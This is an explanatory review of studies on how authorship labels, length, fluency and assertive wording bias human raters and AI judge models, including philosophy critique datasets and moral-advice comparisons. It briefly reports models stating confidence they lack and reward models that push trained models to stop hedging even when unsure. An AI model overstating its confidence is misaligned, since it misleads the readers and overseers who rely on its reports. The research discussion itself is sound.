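Readers who believe that an AI wrote a text may judge it more harshly. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 different styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of 30 of these retellings. Then 556 people and 13 language models compared pairs of passages, one by Queneau (in English translation) and one by GPT-4, and picked the one that better matched the named style. Some saw no author labels,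 some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's passages 13.7 points more often when the labels credited them to a human, and language models did so 34.3 points more often. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. Queneau's prestige can't fully explain the effect on the models, because the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" affected them in much the same way. In a second experiment, 14 models compared passages written by each of the 14 with Queneau's, and the difference was 25.8 points.

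One of the styles, the lipogram, has something close to a correct answer because the text must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". Queneau's translator never broke the rule, and GPT-4 broke it nine times. The language models chose GPT-4's lipogram 28.9% of the time with correct labels and 63.9% of the time with reversed ones. People chose it less often when the labels were reversed, 18.2% of the time compared with 38.7%. Only 31 people judged this pair with correct labels and 33 with reversed ones, but they did not excuse GPT-4's mistakes when its text was labeled as human.

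The models also gave reasons for their choices, and they often used the same reason to support the other text when the labels changed. Haverals and Martin looked at cases where a model judged a pair once with each set of labels and appealed to rule-following both times. In 30.1% of these cases, the model used rule-following to favour one text the first time and the other text the second time. With appeals to clarity, this happened in only 9.0% of cases. A plausible written justification is therefore weak evidence that a judge model has responded to the text and not to the label.

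For human readers, the effect may depend on how they give their verdict. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories, both written by Claude but labelled with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. Average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. These differences were not statistically significant, though the study was too small to detect a slight penalty. The label did change how much work people thought was involved. They estimated that a story took about 148 minutes to write when it carried the human name and 6 minutes when it carried Claude's.

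The two results are compatible. Haverals and Martin had people choose between two passages of similar quality, one labeled as human and the other as AI, so even a slight preference could determine the choice. The same preference would hardly show up in ratings on a seven-point scale.

A label is not part of the prose, so its effect is not fluency bias. But readers without a label may guess from the style that an AI wrote the text, and then polish itself can lower the score. The faded printouts suggest how this might happen. Readers who know that smooth prose now takes no effort to produce may try to discount it, and may discount it too much. This would also lower the scores of human authors who happen to write like chatbots.

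### What philosophers say about AI prose

*How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?*, a September 2025 post on the blog Leiter Reports, reproduces an essay that the philosopher Jason Bridges had ChatGPT write. Bridges asked for an argument that T. M. Scanlon's contractualism misses how our moral reasons come from particular people. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one somebody could reasonably reject. The philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, called the essay "alarmingly competent".

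The essay is polished, with numbered sections, a reply on Scanlon's behalf, and references to Emmanuel Levinas and Iris Murdoch. But its central objection, that general principles about friendship can't capture what I owe to a particular friend, appears in the first section and again in the third with little added. The essay never considers the obvious answer that a principle about friendship could bind me to a particular friend, just as a general principle about promises binds me to the person I made a promise to. It could still earn a good mark as student work, which was what worried most commenters. One complained that it had no example to illustrate Scanlon's thinking, and another wanted to see its points without the style.

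Editors and referees of philosophy journals have been less impressed. In the comments on *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran reports receiving about a dozen papers that seemed largely AI-written. Only one looked promising enough to send to a referee. The others had faults such as formal machinery that was never used or a promised argument that never appeared. Daniel Greco describes papers that "go on for pages saying very little". Graham Harman had recently reviewed one in which at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms.

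These faults would get a human paper rejected too, so the rejections need not involve any bias. But we can't judge from the reports how good AI-written philosophy is in general, because editors and referees count only the papers they recognize as AI-written. Easwaran mentions another paper that aroused suspicion only after a referee had commented on it, and better ones may never arouse any. Recognition is also uncertain. One associate professor was completely convinced within 20 minutes that a submission was mostly AI-written, but the journal's editor was not as confident. The post advises referees who become suspicious to stop and write to the editor, since the suspicion may unfairly lower their opinion of the paper.

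Some philosophers think AI authorship is a good reason for caution. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that if an expert wrote a text, that is evidence that its view is worth thinking about, and that this would hold even if a language model had produced exactly the same words. Readers have limited time and can't check every detail, so it helps to know that someone with the right expertise chose the words with care.

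A commenter on the same post lacked that assurance when Claude continued one of their half-written papers. Some of the reasoning was hard to follow, and the commenter had no way of knowing whether it was worth the effort. They had always assumed that difficult reasoning by human authors was. The guru effect depends on this trust, and a reader who doesn't extend it to AI will judge a difficult passage more harshly if it comes from a chatbot than if the same passage comes from a colleague.

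Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. The case for caution is strongest when the reader can't check the argument. A referee reading a long paper outside their specialty has to take some of it on trust, and who wrote it is relevant to how much they should trust it. Someone who spends ten minutes on a 150-word critique can check every step, and has little justification for scoring it lower because an AI wrote it.

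## The effect of assertive wording on scores

A reader who can't check an argument can still notice how sure its author sounds. In everyday life this is often decent evidence. Someone who says that the last bus leaves at 11:40 is more likely to have looked it up than someone who says "around midnight, I think". But a language model can write either sentence without having looked anything up, so the reader may learn very little from its tone.

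### The confidence heuristic

The "confidence heuristic" is the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisors who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One advisor's probabilities were moderate and fairly accurate, while the other's were extreme and overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. They saw the more confident advisor as more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment they also thought that advisor had called more stocks correctly. The preference seemed to be stronger among students who enjoy thinking hard, so philosophers who rate text may be prone to it too.

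People can stop trusting a confident speaker when they catch a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with courtroom witnesses in two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. They found an absolutely sure witness more credible than an unsure one when the witness made no mistake, but less credible when the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half. In the other, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they believed the less confident witness more.

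MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain both results by saying that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they know nothing else about a source. Once people learn how well the source's confidence matches its accuracy, they judge the source by that instead.

### Calibration

This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Suppose an advisor makes 100 predictions, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 come true, the advisor is perfectly calibrated. If only 42 of the 60 come true, the advisor was right 70% of the time when claiming 90%. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

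0.6 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative. An advisor who is 66% confident in every prediction and right 66% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but nobody can tell from the advisor's confidence which predictions to believe.

An answer key makes it possible to measure calibration. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models, all from 2025 or earlier, how confident they were in their answers to the hard questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% confidence on average and had a calibration error of 0.50. GPT-4.1 mini reported 91%, with an error of 0.84. Nearly all of GPT-4.1 mini's error must be overconfidence, because a model that averages 91% confidence has little room to be underconfident. In these runs, the penalty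 for a wrong answer was at least ten times the reward for a right one. The models could decline to answer but almost never did, even when their stated confidence implied that declining would give a higher expected score.

### Why the correction seldom works in philosophy

Later evidence can show that a confident stock forecaster was wrong or that a witness was somewhere else, but it is unlikely to refute someone who confidently asserts that we have free will. Even if philosophical errors did come to light years later, that would not help a rater who sees one short critique by an unknown author and has no record of how often that author has been right. MacCoun and colleagues expect people to rely on an author's confidence in this situation.

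An explanation may show few signs that it is wrong. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered the share of correct answers by about 12 percentage points. Among answers that had to include an explanation, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. The models also rated the problems as easier with the passage. A judge model could find the extra mistakes because it had the worked solutions. An economist could find many of them by working through the problems, but a reader who checked only whether each explanation was internally consistent would have missed most of them.

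Raters do notice some philosophical mistakes. They may see that a step is invalid, think of a counterexample, or remember that Kant didn't hold the view the author attributes to him. The witness experiments suggest that such a discovery will hurt a confident author more than a tentative one. If so, assertive wording raises scores when raters miss a mistake and lowers them when raters catch it. This is a guess, since those experiments concerned testimony rather than arguments. But if it is right, the effect of confidence isn't a fixed amount that can be subtracted from every score.

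### What assertive wording does to human raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early test of whether an assertive tone hides factual mistakes in AI text. Five language models wrote product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. For some answers, the models had a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, and for others they had an instruction to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Crowdworkers, who could look things up, then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a smaller set of answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

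| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most there. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the assertive answers may not have contained more errors than the ordinary ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The error count for the cautious answers was low partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. Still, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the assertive answers, and a large difference in tone seems to be part of the reason.

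Hosking and colleagues also had separate groups rate the answers' assertiveness and overall quality. The two ratings correlated at 0.68, but this could mean that assertive answers seem better or that better answers seem more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This is some evidence that such training makes models sound more assertive, but the models differed in other ways too, so Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary.

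Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the confidence and length of AI answers separately. In their main experiment, 179 people saw answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was right. Each answer expressed one of three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure"), chosen independently of whether it was right, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none.

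Steyvers and colleagues found that more confident wording raised people's estimates of the chance that an answer was right, for all three models, and so did longer explanations. The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone who is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. For the models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, it was about 0.75 to 0.78.

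The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" accompanied an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So it can be rational to rely on an author's tone, but someone has to make sure that the tone tracks the chance of being right, and in philosophy it is hard to see how anyone could check.

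Most of the participants were not experts. On the exam questions, where they also gave their own answers, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right only a third of the time. As with fluency, assertive wording may have less effect on a philosopher who works through a short argument.

### What hedging does to judge models

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) added epistemic markers, such as "I think", "I'm not sure" and "certainly", to answers to factual questions. They then asked five judge models whether each answer was correct. The judge models were given the correct answer, so the markers should have made no difference. The table shows the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge model accepted.

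| Judge model | No marker | Marker of certainty | Marker of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Most of these judge models accepted fewer answers when they were hedged, sometimes far fewer, although GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more. Markers of certainty didn't help. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they had models choose between a right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o chose the right answer 93.3% of the time when neither had a marker and 88.3% of the time when only the right one was hedged. When the wrong answer also had a marker of certainty, the figure rose to 90.3%. Plain statements therefore did best with these judge models, and adding "clearly" and "undoubtedly" to a philosophical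 argument may not raise its score.

Nine people did the same task as the judge models on a sample of 100 answers. They were right 87.3% of the time when the answers had either no markers or markers of certainty, and 87.0% of the time when they had markers of uncertainty. This is consistent with the strong effect of wording that Steyvers and colleagues found, because their participants had no correct answer to compare with. People seem to ignore hedges when they have an answer key and to rely on them when they have none, as is the case for raters of philosophy.

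The bias can change which model wins. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons on ordinary requests. After Lee and colleagues added markers of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran a tougher test on somewhat newer models. They took 351 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A language model rewrote the better answer to be less assertive and the worse one to be more assertive, with instructions to leave the rest alone. The score is the share of a judge model's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting:

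| Judge model | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.4% |

Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically to judge answers, did worst. The seven reward models in the test ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%.

These figures could be too high, because some verdicts would change after any rewriting. They could also be too low, because Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the rewritten pairs and dropped those in which it no longer chose the better answer. This was meant to remove pairs in which the rewriting had changed the quality of the answers. It would also remove pairs in which the assertive tone had led Gemini to choose wrongly, and those are probably the pairs most likely to mislead other judge models.

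*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models preferred direct answers whether or not they were correct, and penalized uncertainty too heavily. The researchers reduced this bias by altering the models' internal activations. Training a language model with an unaltered reward model of this kind would encourage it to stop hedging, even when it should be unsure.

Misreading does not seem to explain why judge models penalize hedging. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes. When two models each gave a clear and repeatable judgment about which answer was more hedged, they agreed 92.5% of the time. Both gave such judgments in only 23% of comparisons, which makes the agreement less impressive. But models could agree about a pair's attributes and still pick different winners, because they gave the attributes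 different weights. *JudgeProfile* ranks the attributes by the absolute size of these weights, so a high rank for hedging would not show whether a model favors or penalizes it.

### One argument for moral realism, stated three ways

All of these experiments try to change the tone and leave everything else alone. That is much harder with a philosophical argument. Here is an invented one for moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. The flat version reads:

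> Some philosophers say that nothing can give us a reason regardless of what we want, so there are no moral facts. But evidence gives us such reasons. If the tests show that I am ill, I have a reason to believe it, however much I want to be well. So some reasons don't depend on what we want, and moral realism is true.

The qualified version is the same up to the last sentence, which it replaces with this:

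> So there are reasons that don't depend on what we want, and this objection to moral realism fails. But moral realism could still be false, because reasons to act may depend on what we want even if reasons to believe do not.

The hedged version ends differently again:

> It seems to me that there are arguably reasons that don't depend on what we want, and I tend to think that moral realism is true.

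The flat version claims more than its argument supports. Answering one objection to moral realism doesn't prove that moral realism is true, and a reason to believe something isn't yet a moral reason to do anything. The qualified version claims only what the argument supports and makes its limits clear, so it is better philosophy and deserves a higher score. The hedged version has the same flaw as the flat one, because "arguably" and "tend to think" express doubt without connecting it to any particular step.

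Suppose the flat and hedged versions each deserve 0.45 and the qualified version deserves 0.70. A rater who likes assertive prose gives the flat version 0.60, the hedged version 0.40 and the qualified version 0.65. The difference of 0.20 between the flat and hedged versions is confidence bias. The qualified version still scores higher than the flat one, but by 0.05 instead of 0.25, and a slightly stronger bias would have reversed their order.

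A researcher who had only the flat and qualified versions, and assumed that they differed only in tone, would conclude that this rater slightly prefers cautious wording. The rater strongly prefers assertive wording, but the qualified version scores slightly higher because its reasoning is better.

As with padding, the rubric determines what counts as merit. If it tells raters to ignore how strongly an author asserts the conclusion, the flat version deserves a higher score, and the qualified version deserves credit only for the point that reasons to act may differ from reasons to believe.

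A rough test for telling the two kinds of hedge apart is whether the same counterexample refutes the sentence with and without the hedge. A single permissible lie refutes "lying is wrong" and also the view of someone who says "I think lying is wrong". It doesn't refute "lying is usually wrong", which is a different claim. Researchers can therefore add or remove "I think" without changing the argument, but not "usually". A language model told to make a critique more assertive may well delete both.

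### Contested questions

It is also unclear whether results from trivia and exam questions carry over to philosophy. Expressing uncertainty is odd in an answer that correctly converts 5 seconds to 5,000 milliseconds, but reasonable in one about whether moral realism is true. A philosopher may take a flat assertion of moral realism as a sign that the author hasn't thought about the objections. Such a rater might prefer tentative wording even when the hedges add nothing, which would be confidence bias in the opposite direction.

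There is little direct evidence on whether raters or judge models prefer qualified answers to contested questions, though some developers of AI evaluations think they should. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes instructions for an AI system that looks for topics on which another model is overconfident. A program checks each answer for hedging markers, and the researchers assume that a well-calibrated model will hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time. That figure is a standard they chose, not a finding about preferences. The check also doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, which would require comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right. The hedged argument for moral realism would pass as easily as the qualified one, because the program only looks for hedging markers and doesn't check whether the doubt is in the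 right place.

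## What has been measured on philosophical and moral text

Several studies have had people or judge models rate philosophical or moral text, but none changed only the length or only the tone of an argument to measure the effect on its score. Two came fairly close, one by paraphrasing critiques and the other by shortening moral answers and adding typos. The rest compared texts that differed in reasoning as well as prose, so they can show which text raters preferred, but not why.

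### The dataset of rated critiques

The Aunt Dahlia critiques come from Cooper and colleagues' Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset. The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Of these positions, 168 came from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and some from volunteers' philosophy coursework.

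Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, but these are not typical of what models write. Cooper and colleagues had models generate many critiques and had their best judge models rate them all. They then looked for critiques on which the judges disagreed, and some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. They picked the final ones from these by hand, for variety and interest.

Six people rated the critiques, and Emery Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings. The August 2026 release has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Cooper rated all but 16 of these critiques, but the release has only 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the critiques have only one rating. If Cooper prefers a certain kind of prose, that preference will affect most of the dataset.

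To see how much the ratings depend on the rater, the team compared scores from people who had rated the same critiques. They measured the distance between two sets of scores as a weighted average of the gaps, with the overall score counting for half. The table shows each person's distance from Emery Cooper's first ratings and, for the same critiques, the distance of GPT-5, the best model at the time.

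| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Between four and six people rated a random sample of 52 critiques from the dataset, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements for seven or eight hours. Two of them rated only part of the sample. Their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. Discussion can lead people to agree for bad reasons, so the raters were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed.

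Three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of the view that only interference by other people can restrict someone's freedom. According to the critique, it is odd to say that a person whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk around, but that a person born without legs is not. Emery Cooper gave the critique 0.35, and the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. All four found it clear, but they disagreed about how convincing the comparison was.

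Agreement between raters does not rule out a shared bias. Except in some early cases, the raters did not see who had written a critique, but Cooper and colleagues say it is often obvious when a language model wrote one. Any prejudice against AI text could therefore also have affected the scores.

### What a model's score on LMCA means

A model that takes the LMCA test reads a position and a critique and returns ratings. Nobody scores the model's own prose, so it can't raise its score by writing at length or sounding sure. But the model may be biased towards long or polished critiques, and this will usually lower its score unless the experts have the same bias.

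The main measure in the 2025 paper compares how a model and an expert rank pairs of critiques of the same position. If the expert scored two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that ranks them the other way round has an error of 0.02, and a model that rates them equally has an error of 0.01. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random guessing.

LMCA's estimated ceiling is 85 on the correlation scale that Epoch AI uses for the newer release. Claude Opus 5, the best model Cooper and colleagues tested in August 2026, scored 73.6, but on a broader index that is 60% LMCA and 40% tests of decision theory and logical consistency. The estimated ceiling for the whole index is about 91. The team loosely expects models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

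But a model might score high without being able to follow an argument. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in the 2025 version are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques they wrote themselves, in a distinct style, are almost always strong. They suspect a judge model could do well just by picking up on these differences.

In an invented example, half of the critiques are model-written and average 0.2, the others average 0.4, and the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.3. A judge model that recognized chatbot prose perfectly, and gave all the model-written critiques one score and all the others a higher one, would reach a correlation of 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33, which is a score of 33, without considering any of the arguments. A length bias might also raise a judge's score, since the team's long critiques are nearly always good.

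LMCA can also test how well models argue. One model writes a new critique of a position that already has rated critiques (three, for example), and a judge model rates the new one after seeing the rubric and the existing ratings. Cooper and colleagues describe the judge's ratings as fairly accurate and hope to add this test to their index. In this test a model's prose does affect its rating, so the model could gain from any bias the judge has.

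### Training a judge model on the critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used LMCA to improve a judge model and found a pattern that looks a lot like fluency or confidence bias. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, and asked it to rate each critique with a single digit, without written reasoning. The rating is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Omitting the reasoning made little difference, since the model's average ranking error was 0.108 without it and 0.100 when the model reasoned at length first.

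They then trained the model to put most of its probability near the expert's rating. They repeated this five times, holding back a different part of the dataset for testing each time, and the trained model always beat the untrained one. Training closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert considered very weak. On one of the five test sets, 100 critiques had an expert rating of 0.1 or less:

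| Author of the weak critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages before training amount to about 17 model-written critiques and 4 human-written ones. The researchers suggest that the untrained model may have treated fluency or confidence as a sign of quality. That would explain only a small part of its error, because it overrated the worthless human-written critiques by more than half the scale and the model-written ones by only about 0.10 more. Most of the error came from failing to detect that the arguments were bad.

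Even the difference between the two groups may result from how model-written critiques were selected for LMCA. Suppose models write 1,000 worthless critiques, 100 of which would fool a typical judge model. If the team keeps 40 of those 100, because high or conflicting ratings drew attention to them, and only 100 of the other 900, then 40 of the 140 critiques in the dataset (29%) will fool a judge model, although the true rate is 10%. These numbers are invented, and the researchers think the real selection effect was fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques because they fooled Qwen 3.6-27B in particular. But the same critiques may well fool different judge models.

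The researchers also tested both versions of the model on paraphrased critiques. The trained model kept its advantage, so it had not just memorized phrases that go with bad critiques. The untrained model's results are more relevant to bias. It gave the paraphrases almost the same ratings as the originals, which suggests that particular words were not responsible for its generous ratings.

Translation into Mandarin replaces every word. The ratings were still generally similar, though noisier, but on two of the five test sets the trained model did worse than the untrained one. This may be partly because the researchers stopped training too early. On one test set, they continued from three passes through the training data to twelve, and the ranking error fell in both languages:

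| Language of the critiques | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

None of this tests for bias toward length or an assertive tone. A faithful paraphrase or translation of a long, assertive critique is normally also long and assertive. A judge model that gave extra credit for either quality would give it to both versions, so its ratings would look stable. The researchers acknowledge that superficial cues could survive paraphrasing.

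It is harder to tell whether polish affected the ratings. If a language model wrote the paraphrases, it probably made the clumsy human critiques smoother, and a judge model with a fluency bias should have scored them higher. The stable ratings would then be some evidence against such a bias. But an average over the whole dataset could hide a change in the ratings of the worthless human-written critiques, so to be confident we would need those ratings from before and after paraphrasing.

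It would also help to know how the trained model rates good critiques written by AI. Because most of the AI critiques in LMCA are weak, the model could have learned to mark down anything that sounds like a chatbot. That would produce the same 0% in the table, but it would be a fluency bias in the opposite direction, and would penalize a model that argues well but still writes like a chatbot.

### Moral explanations by students and GPT-4

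In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) added a comparison of quality in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, is or isn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one explanation in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. Participants judged the explanations before they learned that a computer had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one had.

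For each question, a participant's score could range from −10, if they chose GPT-4 in all ten pairs, to 10, if they always chose the student. The average was −2.96 for which author seemed more intelligent, −2.40 for which seemed more rational, and −2.10 for which answer the participant agreed with more. There was no difference on compassion. The students' answers were the best of those written by 68 students, but GPT-4's were its first attempts.

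Aharoni and colleagues knew that length could affect the result. GPT-4's first answers were much longer than the students', so the researchers asked it to answer directly and in at most 600 characters. Its answers then averaged 405 characters, 25% more than the students' average of 324. The researchers did not shorten the answers further because they wanted ones that people might actually get from GPT-4, but they adjusted the line spacing to make the difference less visible.

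The researchers controlled some other features better, correcting grammatical mistakes in both sets of answers and cutting phrases like "In my opinion", with which GPT-4 had started almost every answer. So neither those mistakes nor that hedge can explain the preference, but vocabulary still could. When participants later learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 70% listed word choice and 70% listed length among the differences they had noticed.

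The answers about the robbery show why it is hard to tell what people were responding to. The student wrote 46 words, saying that the robber hurt an innocent man, whether or not he pulled the trigger, and took a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote 58 words, saying that he threatened the victim's life, violated his "right to safety and personal autonomy", and kept up "a cycle of addiction and harm". GPT-4's answer is longer and more formal, but it also states more exactly what is wrong with pointing a gun at someone, and a fair rater could prefer it for that reason.

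*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the result to style. Style could explain why the differences were large on intelligence and rationality, which formal prose might suggest, but absent on compassion. But better reasons could also explain this pattern. The original experiment did not vary style or length separately from content, so it can't show which explanation is right.

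### Shorter answers with typos

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) came closer to varying the prose alone in *A moral Turing test*. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. The hardest were "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a bridge to save five. Each response was a yes or no with a written justification. New participants then guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

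Participants guessed the author correctly 64% of the time for the responses by people and davinci-002, and 71% of the time for those by people and davinci-003. They tended to attribute longer responses to AI, along with responses that had no typos or did not use the first person. But none of these features predicted whether they agreed with the original responses. (The paper's abstract suggests that all of them influenced agreement, but the results show this only for the first person, and only in a set of rewritten responses.)

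This is the most direct evidence that length might not matter much for moral text, but it is weak. The longer responses may have made different arguments from the shorter ones, and agreement does not measure quality. Someone who thinks it is wrong to push the man will probably agree with a poor justification for not pushing him. Participants agreed more often when a justification contained words like "murder", and less often when it mentioned saving lives, so the content clearly affected them.

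To make the AI responses harder to detect, Garcia and colleagues had a language model rewrite the ones written by davinci-002. They told it to keep the ideas, use simple language, stay under 120 characters, make an occasional spelling mistake, and imitate examples by real people. The rewritten responses no longer differed from the human ones in length or number of typos.

In personal dilemmas, participants had agreed more with davinci-003's responses than with people's. This preference disappeared with the rewritten responses, which Garcia and colleagues think shows that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. But the rewritten responses came from davinci-002, and participants had shown no statistically significant preference for that model's original responses. Davinci-003 was also less likely than people to endorse sacrificing someone in personal dilemmas,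 so participants may simply have liked its verdicts.

Even a clear drop after rewriting would not have isolated the effect of length, because the instructions also changed spelling and vocabulary. Shortening a justification of several sentences to 120 characters would also almost certainly remove some of its reasons.

Participants also agreed less with responses they believed were AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. Because they associated length with AI, length could have reduced agreement by making an answer seem AI-written. But no link between length and agreement appeared, so any such effect was either too small to detect or offset by something else.

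### An expert ethicist and AI

In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-4o's moral advice with an expert's. They took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had 900 people rate Appiah's advice and GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but there was no significant difference in how nuanced they found it.

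If polished prose raised every rating, it should have raised the ratings for nuance too. It may have done so, and hidden a clear lead that Appiah's advice deserved. As with the students' explanations, the two sets of advice gave different reasons in different words, so the comparison does not isolate length, fluency or confidence. In an interview with Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised treating such studies with skepticism.

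Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column. They also recruited better judges than most studies do, adding 17 academics and members of the clergy with expertise in ethics to 100 people from an online platform and 69 business students. None of the judges knew which advice came from AI.

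Participants who rated one piece of advice at a time found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. Those who compared the two chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and business students 51.3%. Only 11 experts made these comparisons, so the true rate for experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. In a later experiment, 212 online participants who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time.

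These results don't show that matching the style shrank GPT-4o's advantage over Appiah, because the models, dilemmas and questions also differed. One example reply is also a loose control for style, since GPT-4 could pick up Appiah's manner and still write more smoothly. Meincke and colleagues say that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together.

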